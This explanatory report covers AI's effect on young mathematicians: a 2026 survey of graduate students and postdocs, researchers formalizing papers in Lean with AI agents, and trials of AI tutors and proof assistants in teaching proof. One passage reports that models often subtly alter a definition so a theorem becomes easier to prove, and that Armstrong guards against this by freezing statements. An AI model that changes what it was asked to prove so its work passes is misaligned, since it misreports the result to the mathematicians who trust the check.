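Graduate students and postdocs have the most at stake in how mathematics deals with AI-generated proofs, because most of them still need papers to win a permanent job. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed them in September 2026. Their paper, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

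### The survey and its limits

Brandenberger and colleagues first surveyed mathematics students at MIT. They then put an expanded version of the survey online from September 17 to October 8 and asked contacts at other universities to forward it to their departments. It also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States, with others in Canada, India and four European countries.

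The table gives the survey's main results. The figures come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), which took them from the survey's charts.

| Question | Result | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics gone up or down? | 70% down, 9% up | 266 |
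| Have you considered changing your plans on account of AI? | 81% yes | 267 |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder, 7% easier | 262 |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less, 10% more | 263 |
| How would you feel if AI solved a problem you had worked on? | 77% unhappy | 264 |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 55% no, 31% yes | 230 |

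Respondents use models mainly to support their work on proofs. Of the 227 who listed their uses, 85% use them to search the literature and 68% to look for errors. Just over half have used a model to prove a specific result, but only 13% have had one produce a complete proof.

Much of this use is reluctant. Of 181 people who said how they pay for a subscription, 62% use at least some of their own money. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top ChatGPT plan. One person would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but feels pressure to keep up with competitors who do, and would gladly follow strict rules if the whole field agreed on them.

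Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check". Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, and people worried about AI had more reason to fill it in. If only 40% of early-career mathematicians had really become less likely to stay, they would have had to be three and a half times as likely to answer as the rest to produce a result of 70%. That is possible, but a large minority would still have doubts about their careers.

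The question about staying also doesn't measure how much someone's chance of staying changed, or why. Someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Funding could be part of the explanation. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after major changes to US science funding began in early 2025. The share who thought they would probably stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than it had been six months earlier. The funding changes had nothing to do with AI, and they also affected the National Science Foundation, which funds mathematics. But AI clearly matters to the mathematicians, since 81% had considered changing their plans specifically because of it.

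Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all of them answered before the Riemann proof. Opinions had already changed quickly that year. In February the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer as believing that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a model producing a genuinely new idea. The survey therefore reflects opinion during a few weeks of autumn 2026. It also records intentions, and only later counts of job applications and departures can show how many people act on them.

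### Working on a problem that a model might solve first

In their written answers, respondents repeatedly mention a fear of being scooped, or having someone else publish their result first. One respondent's group showed unfinished work to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent had lost the will to work on at least two projects, because a model might solve the problem after they had spent two months on it. A third thinks it is no longer safe to mention open problems in a paper.

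In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin, a doctoral student at Caltech, explains why sharing an unfinished idea has become riskier. The student has a promising plan for a proof that would take a person three to six months and about 70 pages to carry out. A colleague who heard the plan would be unlikely to spend months stealing it, and others would disapprove. With a frontier model, the same colleague could perhaps write up the result for about $200. A student now has to weigh that risk against the advice that comes from talking about an idea.

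Respondents also worry about hiring and funding. One asks how a hiring committee will know that a candidate is clever if AI can replicate the candidate's papers, a problem that professors who established their reputations before AI do not have. Another finds it hard to imagine anyone funding the work of explaining and absorbing AI-generated proofs on a large scale.

Other answers are more cheerful, at least in part. One person is fairly relaxed about models proving theorems because, to them, the point was always to know the answer, however it was found. Another is relieved that new results will count for less and hopes this will end the pressure to publish constantly. A third gets more done now but has become much more pessimistic, and expects AI to overtake people at big-picture thinking within a year or so.

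### Explainer, sanity checker and problem solver

*Large language models in math* (Pixton, August 2026) describes what models were and were not doing for Aaron Pixton's research. They write code for examples that are too messy to compute by hand, format his slides and search the literature. In 2025, for instance, he suspected that every connected network has a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the number of the network's spanning trees (the ways to keep just enough links to hold it together). Keywords are little help in searching for an idea like that, but a model's search by meaning immediately got him very close to what he was looking for.

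Pixton has also tried using models to understand mathematics better, but he finds that they explain other people's papers poorly. They either give too many unimportant details or shorten the paper so much that the summary is wrong or empty. He considers such summaries dangerous because they can make a reader miss a critical hypothesis.

Models do better at sanity-checking his own ideas. While thinking alone, he reaches a statement he can't settle, perhaps because he has forgotten a standard argument or because two things he believes seem to contradict each other. He writes a self-contained description of the question, sends it to a model and takes a break, since a serious answer can take up to three hours. Writing the description is often enough to clear up the confusion. If it isn't, he can tell at a glance whether the model has found a simple proof or a counterexample. If the reply is a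 long argument, he has to check it himself, and he may decide not to bother.

He had not found models particularly useful for solving problems. Many of his questions are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and models seem to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a given statement. Their proofs can also waste his time. He once asked a model to prove something by an approach he suggested, and it returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation that he had missed, but each of the other three relied on very believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. In hindsight, he would have kept the observation and ignored the rest.

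Pixton doesn't think models speed up his research by more than about 15%, while one of the survey's respondents reports writing code dozens or hundreds of times faster. Both could be right. If coding, formatting and searching take up a tenth of a mathematician's time, doing them instantly makes the whole job only 11% faster. Both figures are personal estimates, and neither person did the same project twice, once with a model and once without.

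### Checking one's own papers in Lean

Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that he now routinely has doubtful lemmas checked in Lean, so he doesn't need to spend days wondering about them. He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and says he was probably the worst student, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that models had formalized his papers correctly. In his field, a paper of over 100 pages may have five or six nearly separate parts that must fit together at the end. Verifying each part along the way lets him take bigger risks with the next one.

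Armstrong (2026) explains in *Autoformalization is now very easy* how to formalize a paper in Lean. He puts the paper in a private online repository and asks one AI agent to run the project. This agent maps the proof as a graph of which statements imply which. The most important statements then go into Lean in a "frozen" form that no agent can change. Up to 12 other agents write and audit the proofs. Armstrong gives most of the writing to a cheap model, which gets about 80% of it right, and has stronger models repair the rest. Formalizing one of his joint papers, which is 145 pages long, took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code.

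De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* that models often change a definition slightly in a way that makes the theorem much easier to prove. Freezing the statements guards against this. Learning to read Lean well enough to notice such a change takes much less time than writing proofs in it. In *A beginner's guide on how to autoformalize mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game their group used for practice. A model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and the players had to work out which version was wrong and why.

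The group studies phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that record its strength but not its phase. An X-ray detector, for example, records how bright the scattered light is at each point but not the timing of the waves. In March 2026 members of the group were stuck on a question of stability, which is whether small errors in the measurements cause only small errors in the recovered signal. They had reduced part of the problem to one main lemma, and GPT-5.4 gave a largely incorrect proof of it. Because they knew the problem well, they saw that the proof's overall strategy was sensible. They combined it with their own notes, guided the model through the missing details and had a Lean proof in less than 72 hours.

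In Poincaré's terms, the model supplied a combination of ideas and the mathematicians recognized it was worth keeping. De Dios Pont and colleagues stress that they had many more failures than successes and that the models mostly made no progress and produced nonsense. One usable strategy among many useless ones is weak evidence that the model offers good guidance, but it shows how much an expert's intuition can add to the model's output. A model's suggestions can also narrow a person's own search. One survey respondent missed some obvious observations because the model had not listed them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

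Asking more models for a second opinion did not always protect the group from errors. Five independent agents once certified essentially the same argument, which was completely wrong, evidently because they were prone to the same mistake. In another case, a model's proof of a major conjecture contained no error of its own but relied on a published result that had a gap.

Lean catches errors like these if the formal proof includes the cited results, but it can leave mathematicians with a theorem they don't understand. When GPT-5.4 quickly produced a technical construction that the group doubted, Lean confirmed it within 48 hours. The members still "did not feel that [they] had a proof", so they went back to understand the argument, generalize it and trace its ideas. For another result, one member found a new mechanism behind the proof while preparing a talk, which lends some support to Tao's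 suggestion that authors should be able to give a talk on their proof.

Anyone can compile the group's Lean proofs, but its account of the time saved is less certain. Using models to extend the stability result to more general cases took about six weeks, which the group estimates is as long as writing the proof carefully by hand would have taken. The group preferred working with models because it found this more instructive and enjoyable.

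### Rewards for theorems and the value of struggle

How much mathematicians lose by giving up part of the proving depends on why they were doing it. Bessis, who left research and founded a machine-learning company, argues that the profession has long rewarded the wrong part of its work. In his half-joking version of its unwritten rules, definitions earn zero points, exposition earns negative points, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that exposition "is work for second-rate minds".

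David Bessis's main example is his own career. He made his reputation by solving a classical problem, but he is prouder of the definitions that made the solution possible. He calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who came up with the definitions. He announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote it up. He thinks that claiming it removed any incentive for others to write it up either.

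Bessis accepts that the system worked while people had to invent concepts to prove hard theorems. He expects AI to break this link between concepts and proofs, partly by connecting results that no single person has read. Out of millions of papers, a mathematician reads a few hundred in a career, and the missing step in a proof may already be in one of the others. In the spring of 2026, before Alpöge's proof appeared that November, Bessis imagined an AI company releasing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and asked what mathematicians would say. He advised them to start explaining at once that their product is understanding, because after such a proof the explanation would sound like an excuse.

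A mathematics professor who commented on the essay did not recognize this picture of the profession, and said that colleagues seemed to care more about what a person brings to their particular community. But hiring committees still have to compare candidates, and the survey's respondents expect them to do it by counting theorems.

Others fear losing the struggle of working through mathematics themselves. One respondent, who builds intuition for a problem by studying earlier attempts and running into dead ends, compares an AI-generated proof to a solidly built bridge between two mountains. Someone who only crosses the bridge has never touched the rock below and doesn't know why the bridge had to stand there. Another respondent sometimes has AI explain a difficult argument in a paper, and finds that each time makes it harder to work through the next argument alone.

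The Caltech student thinks this could cut off the supply of new mathematicians. Supervisors often start doctoral students on tractable problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case, and students learn the techniques of their field by solving them. Models are now good at these problems. If journals stop accepting such results, a student's first publishable theorem may be out of reach. Gowers, whom the student cites, points out that the new standard might be to prove, with a model's help, something the model cannot prove alone, which could be easier. That could help students publish, but it might not give them the same practice.

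Bessis agrees with those who value struggle that copying a solution teaches a person nothing, because the benefit of mathematics lies in how it changes the way people think. Proving theorems can be necessary exercise even if theorems are overrated as products. In that case, better rewards for explanation would not be enough, and students would also need time to prove things that a model could prove in an hour. One respondent suggests giving a doctoral student a good project even if ChatGPT could do it. The respondent gained a mentor and a first publication by doing simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed.

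Formalization could provide some of this exercise. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalizing mathematics makes people understand it better. De Dios Pont and colleagues agree from experience. One of their original proofs was so hard to formalize that they worked with models to find a more elementary one, and building a Lean library taught them how the results in their field depend on one another. Taylor adds that formalizing by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding. Having agents do all the formalizing, as Armstrong does, checks the theorem but loses most of that benefit.

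These experts learned their subject before models could help, so their success does not show that someone trained with models would recognize a good strategy in a faulty proof. Both they and the respondents who feel their grasp slipping are also judging their own understanding. A better test would be to have two comparable groups learn a proof, one with a model and one without, then explain it weeks later and adapt it to a new case. This would be easiest to arrange with students.

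## Studies of students learning proof with models and proof assistants

A test of whether students learn proof with a model must first define what they should learn. In 1990 the South African mathematics educator Michael de Villiers listed five functions of proof: verification, explanation, systematization, discovery and communication. He thought teachers put too much weight on verification. Proofs in a first-year course rarely serve that purpose, since nobody doubts the theorems.

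Gila Hanna, who has studied the teaching of proof for decades, distinguishes proofs that only prove from proofs that also explain. One of her examples is the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction checks the formula for n = 1 and then shows that it stays true when n grows by one. This establishes the formula without showing where it comes from. For a proof that also explains the formula, we can write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Writing proofs also teaches students to argue, which means stating their assumptions, dealing with every case and noticing when a step doesn't follow.

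Teachers used to take a correct homework proof as a fair sign that a student could do these things. Students could always copy from a friend, but now any of them can get a proof of a textbook exercise from a model in minutes. Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas (2025), in *Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses*, note that software for detecting AI-written work has not proved reliable. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can make students appear mathematically fluent whether or not the mathematics is correct. The most useful studies therefore measure what students can do after they lose access to the tool.

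### A randomized trial in a Turkish high school

The strongest evidence comes from school mathematics, not proof writing. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; journal version 2025).

An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice:

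- Students in the first group had only their notes and textbook.
- The second group also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT.
- The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same interface but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The table shows the textbook group's average scores and, for the other groups, those averages plus the estimated effect of the tool.

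| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was 5.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the harm is fairly certain, though its size is unclear. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students with a textbook.

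Bastani and colleagues favor the explanation that GPT Base did harm because students used it as a "crutch". Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Wrong methods learned from the model are another possible cause, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. If they were the cause, students should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones it usually got wrong. However, logical errors, its most common kind, strongly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems.

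If that explanation is right, a more accurate model would not remove the harm and might increase it, because students have more reason to copy when the answers are correct. The trial tested only GPT-4, so it cannot settle this. It also can't show which feature of GPT Tutor protected students, since the tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. And because the exam immediately followed the practice, the trial did not measure what students remembered weeks later.

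Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. This is a reason for caution about studies that only ask students whether a tool helped.

### A tutor for proof homework

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, studied proof writing in a discrete mathematics course with 308 students. They randomly assigned 77 volunteers to get access to an AI tutor after the first midterm exam and another 78 to get it after the second. 145 students finished the study. No one could use AI in the exams.

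The tutor had two parts. In one, students pasted in a draft of their proof, and the program returned general comments and highlighted the passages with problems. It worked from the instructor's solution and did not allow conversation. The other was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, with instructions to ask questions and give partial hints.

While only the first group had the tutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher than the other group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. The difference disappeared once everyone had access. On the second midterm, which the other group took before getting the tutor, the first group scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported figures are consistent with a true effect between a loss of about 5 points and a gain of about 1, so the tutor probably did not improve exam results much and may have slightly lowered them.

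Chen and colleagues also compared heavy and light users of the tutor. After they adjusted for confidence and earlier exam results, every 100 additional chatbot messages were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Draft reviews showed no such link. The chatbot withheld answers in all 80 conversations that the researchers audited.

The study does not show that students should write a draft before they get any help, though that may be good advice. Struggling students used the chatbot more, and they might have done badly anyway. To compare the chatbot with the draft reviews, researchers would have to give some students only the chatbot and others only the reviews. Students could also use other AI tools for their homework, so the group without the tutor may have used a model too.

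### Feedback that has to preserve mistakes

Good feedback on a draft proof depends on finding its errors, which models sometimes miss. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' work. The student writes a proof in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Lean one step at a time. If a step fails, a second part of the system finds a valid next step, and a third turns that step into a hint.

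The translation has to keep the student's mistakes so that Lean can reject them. If the model silently repaired a bad step, as can happen when models formalize research, the tutor would mark a wrong proof as correct.

Lean also doesn't detect some of the faults that a teacher would mark. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) asks that feedback point out imprecise language and needless complexity as well as gaps in the logic. A proof can pass Lean after translation and still be confusing to read. Even accurate comments don't guarantee learning. In Chen and colleagues' study at Carnegie Mellon, students who received reviews of their drafts handed in better homework but did no better in exams.

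### Students checking a model's proofs

Klawa and colleagues instead let students use Microsoft Copilot for all their work in three online courses at Indiana University East in spring 2025, two in abstract algebra and one in topology. Students had to evaluate Copilot's answers and take responsibility for what they submitted. Homework proofs could use only results already covered in the course, and students had to cite these by number. This restriction is useful because a model will often prove an exercise from a stronger theorem that the class has not reached, which defeats the purpose of the exercise.

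One student described working with Copilot's proofs as "more like debugging code than writing a proof". Another thought "the fact it wasn't always right was really helpful", because it forced them to think through the problem. Others disliked the tool's effect on class discussions, where some posts seemed to come straight from Copilot.

These impressions come from 19 survey responses by 17 of the 59 students invited, and from interviews with four students. The researchers did not measure learning, and they acknowledge that students may have understood less than they thought. In 8 of the 19 responses, students said they had not used AI for the course, and seven regarded using it for coursework as cheating, even though the rules allowed it.

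The benefit of an unreliable assistant may also be temporary. On undergraduate exercises in 2025, Copilot made mistakes that students found "very obvious to spot". Current models make far fewer mistakes, so a student who checks a model's proofs of standard exercises may find nothing to correct and soon stop looking. Teachers who want students to practice finding errors will increasingly have to insert them deliberately.

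### What students gained from Lean

Proof assistants offer another kind of feedback, and teachers used them long before language models could write proofs. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) reports that a course in Warsaw used one to teach logic in 1975. Yan and colleagues, in *Human Machine Collaboration*, give three reasons to use Lean in teaching: students have to choose a proof strategy at the start, they get instant feedback while exploring on their own, and they meet formal logic where they need it. But students also have to learn Lean's commands.

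Thoma and Iannone (2021) looked for effects of Lean on students' handwritten proofs in *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*. They studied a 300-student first-year course at a British university. The professor ran voluntary evening Lean workshops, and near the end of term Thoma and Iannone asked 36 students to prove a statement about perfect and abundant numbers.

A number is perfect if its divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number, and abundant if they add up to more than that. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Students first had to decide whether this statement was true: multiplying a perfect number by a positive whole number k always gives an abundant number. For k = 2, 6 becomes 12, which is abundant because its divisors add up to 28, more than 24. The statement fails only for k = 1, which leaves the number perfect.

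| Quality of the proof | Regular Lean users | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with at most minor inaccuracies | 6 | 7 |
| Good progress, but incomplete or invalid | 0 | 5 |
| Little or no progress | 1 | 17 |

The Lean users also wrote their proofs differently. One student, whom the paper calls Leonardo, divided his proof into lemmas and dealt with each in turn. Other Lean users wrote full sentences, defined each symbol and used a new letter for each new object. Some students who did not use Lean also had valid arguments, but wrote them as a chain of equalities and inequalities with no explanation.

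Lean did not help everyone. One Lean user spent the task trying to find the right notation, introduced a symbol borrowed from computer science, and never reached a proof. He did not try any numerical examples. A few might have shown him that the multiplied divisors already add up to the required total, and the proof is short once that is clear.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from Lean. The Lean users were volunteers who spent extra evenings doing mathematics with their professor. Thoma and Iannone found no significant difference between them and the other students on a test in the second week, which makes it less likely that the users started out better. But that test did not measure enthusiasm, and enthusiastic students might have improved just as much in evening workshops without a computer. Thoma and Iannone decline to draw conclusions about achievement.

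### What the syntax cost them

Most students in the course never became Lean users, and only 18 attended the workshops regularly. *Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics* (Iannone and Thoma, 2023) reports answers about Lean from 99 students in the same course, who could give more than one reason for not using it. Lack of time was the most common reason, chosen by 49, followed by the difficulty of the language, chosen by 23. One student said that using Lean was "just like talking math in French".

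At least eight students saw no connection between writing Lean and writing proofs by hand, but those who persisted often saw one. One user said he now noticed when he had assumed that a prime number was odd, forgetting 2. Another found that Lean could require rigor too early, because he found solutions more slowly when he tried to make everything rigorous from the start than when he first thought about the problem intuitively. Another difficulty is that Lean always displays the next goal, so a student can finish a proof without ever looking at the whole argument.

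A later pilot at the University of Zurich shows how hard it is to interpret results from volunteers. In *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara (2025) describe offering first-year students weekly 45-minute Lean sessions. Of the 78 students in the course, 12 were interested, seven came and five stayed.

| Measure | Lean students | Other students | Could chance explain the gap? |
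|---|---|---|---|
| First exercise sheet (out of 20) | 18.7 | 18.2 | Not tested |
| Final exam (out of 60) | 46.0 (5 students) | 34.9 (52 students) | Unlikely (p = 0.006) |
| Interview on four proofs (out of 48) | 28.8 (5 students) | 24.0 (4 students) | Easily (p = 0.49) |

The 11-point gap on the exam is large, but the significance test only addresses chance, not the likelihood that the five students who stayed with an optional extra class were unusually committed. One of them already had a computer science degree and had formalized mathematics in Lean before. Bottoni and colleagues cite the similar scores on the first exercise sheet as evidence that the groups started out equal, but almost everyone did well on that sheet, so it could hardly distinguish a good student from an excellent one.

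The students' comments suggest both a benefit and a drawback. One student had learned to start standard kinds of proof automatically, "almost like mathematical muscle memory", but spent most of the exam on algebraic manipulations. Lean's simplification command normally does these, so students who rely on it don't practice them.

### From the screen to paper

Some teachers present Lean and paper proofs side by side because moving between them is difficult. In Heather Macbeth's course *The Mechanics of Proof*, described by Tran Minh and colleagues, each statement is proved first in prose and then in Lean. Another course presented prose, symbolic logic and Lean as separate languages so that students would not confuse them.

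Other teachers change the language students use to write proofs. Patrick Massot's Verbose Lean and the Waterproof project in Eindhoven let students write in restricted but readable sentences, such as "Fix ε > 0", that the software can check. A finished file looks much more like a textbook page. Students have fewer commands to memorize, though they still have to use sentence forms the program accepts.

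*Hazel Prover* (2026) describes a proof assistant for structural induction, a method for proving facts about objects built up from smaller ones, such as lists. Its designers found that students needed to do the same work on screen as on paper, not just see proofs that looked the same. If the program evaluates expressions automatically, students don't practice evaluating them in their heads, which they will have to do in an exam. Students were more confident about paper proofs after using the tool, but that doesn't establish that they wrote better ones, because confidence and performance can diverge widely, as they did for the Turkish students.

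Tran Minh and colleagues found relatively few studies of how proof assistants affect the ability to write ordinary proofs, and no systematic comparison of different proof assistants for teaching. One of the more careful projects they describe led students from formal to textbook proofs through three intermediate levels. The researchers concluded that teachers greatly underestimate how hard this transition is. The students made progress, and formal notation was not the main difficulty, at least for computer science students.

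### When a model can write the Lean

Current models can write a whole proof, but all this classroom research was done when students had to write most of their Lean themselves. Even then, GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next line of code, simplified some exercises so much that the Zurich teachers switched it off.

A Lean file that compiles is therefore no better evidence of a student's ability than a correct prose proof, and the student may have produced it without understanding any of the error messages.

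On the other hand, the main reason students gave up on Lean, apart from lack of time, was its syntax, which a model can now write for them. A student could write "split into the cases p = 2 and p odd", have the model translate this into Lean, and see what remains to be proved. The student would still choose the argument, and Lean would still detect a forgotten case.

Students may not gain as much this way. Perhaps the Lean users in Britain wrote well-organized proofs because Lean made them think in goals and subgoals. If so, a model that handles only the commands would do no harm. Or perhaps they learned precision by typing every detail and correcting it when Lean rejected it. To allow for both possibilities, a teacher can have students write their first proofs in Lean without a model, in a supervised room, and let them use a model for translation later.

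### An assignment with a planted flaw

When every student has access to a model, an assignment on the abundant-number statement might begin with the instructor handing out the following proof, written by a model.

> **Claim.** If n is perfect, then kn is abundant for every positive whole number k.
>
> **Proof.** The divisors of n add up to 2n. Multiply each of them by k. The results are all divisors of kn, and they add up to 2kn. The number 1 is also a divisor of kn. The divisors of kn therefore add up to at least 2kn + 1, so kn is abundant.

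Students have a few days to find the flaw, give a counterexample, and repair the proof, using any tools they like. Every sentence of the proof is true except the last, which wrongly assumes that 1 is not already in the list of multiplied divisors. When k = 1, multiplying leaves 1 on the list, so the proof counts it twice. The counterexample is 6 × 1 = 6, since 6 is perfect and not abundant.

Requiring k to be greater than 1 fixes the proof. Every multiplied divisor is then at least k, so 1 is a new divisor. A student who tried to formalize the flawed version in Lean would get stuck at this point, with no way to prove the goal that 1 is not on the list.

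A model can do all of this in seconds, so the written answer should earn few marks. Most of the credit comes from a conversation of about ten minutes, without notes or devices, in which the examiner changes the problem.

| Examiner's question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Could we repair the proof by assuming n > 1 instead? | No. The example with n = 6 and k = 1 still fails. |
| What if n is abundant instead of perfect? | The multiplied divisors already add up to more than 2kn, so the result holds even for k = 1. |
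| What does the argument tell us about n = 4 and k = 3? | The divisors of 4 add up to 7, so those of 12 add up to at least 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. Abundance requires more than 24, so the argument doesn't settle it. The true sum is 28, so 12 is abundant for other reasons. |

These questions test whether students can explain the proof, adapt it and say where it stops working. Klowden and Tao say that being able to explain and defend a proof still works as a marker of understanding, although they wonder how long it will distinguish people from AI. That worry does not apply to a student alone in a room with an examiner. Students might rehearse with a model beforehand, but a student who can then answer unexpected variations has learned the proof.

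The main drawback is the examining time, which comes to 51 hours at ten minutes per student for a course of 308 like the one at Carnegie Mellon. Ten teaching assistants could share the work, or the instructor could examine a random quarter of the class on each assignment, so that everyone has to prepare. Oral exams also disadvantage some students for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Among the Lean students interviewed in Zurich, the one with the lowest score said he had a phobia of oral exams. Repairing somebody else's proof is also easier than writing one from scratch, so students need to write some of their own under supervision too.

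### Restrict the tools, teach with them or change the exams

Tao wants teachers to restrict AI tools "quite tightly" when they train young mathematicians, because "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework". The results from Turkey and Carnegie Mellon fit that remark well, since students in both places did better work with assistance but did not do better on exams. The results support restricting open-ended chat during practice more than they support banning every tool, because GPT Tutor and the draft reviews did no detectable harm. A ban on homework help is also nearly impossible to enforce and would mostly disadvantage honest students.

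Klawa and colleagues' rules don't push students to hide their use of AI. They also let a teacher discuss openly what a bad machine-written proof looks like, which students will need to know after they graduate. But the rules work only if students evaluate what the model gives them, and a teacher can't tell from a polished submission whether they did.

*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* proposes that graduate programs explicitly assess mathematical judgment. Graduate students already take oral exams and defend their dissertations, so programs could do this partly by changing the questions they ask. Supervised and oral exams show what a student can do alone, but they do not by themselves make students practice properly. The Turkish students knew that they would take an unaided exam minutes later and that it counted toward their grades, and many still asked for the answers. But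 the practice problems also counted, which rewarded copying. A teacher could stop grading practice, though some students would then skip it.

| Claim | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Open chat during practice can lower unaided scores | Randomized trial in school mathematics, with GPT-4 |
| A tutor that gives hints can largely avoid this harm | The same trial |
| An AI tutor can improve proof homework without improving exams | Random early access in one university course |
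| Heavy chatbot use causes lower exam scores | Correlation only |
| Learning Lean improves proofs on paper | Small comparisons involving volunteers |
| Checking a model's proofs teaches students to prove things | Students' impressions |
| Tight restrictions produce better mathematicians | Opinion, with indirect support from the Turkish trial |
| Oral exams on judgment improve training | Opinion |

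For now, teachers of proof therefore have to rely on reasonable guesses. A cautious teacher could have students attempt each proof alone before they get help, prefer tools that comment on drafts, and base most of the grade on unaided work.

Existing methods could produce better evidence if studies included more students. The harm from GPT Base was about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a simple trial needs about 400 students in each group. Chen and colleagues had just over 70, and the Zurich pilot had five Lean students. Several universities could pool their introductory proof courses, randomly assign students to different tools, and set the same unaided exam a month later. The exam should include at least one proof that students have to adapt to a case they have not seen.
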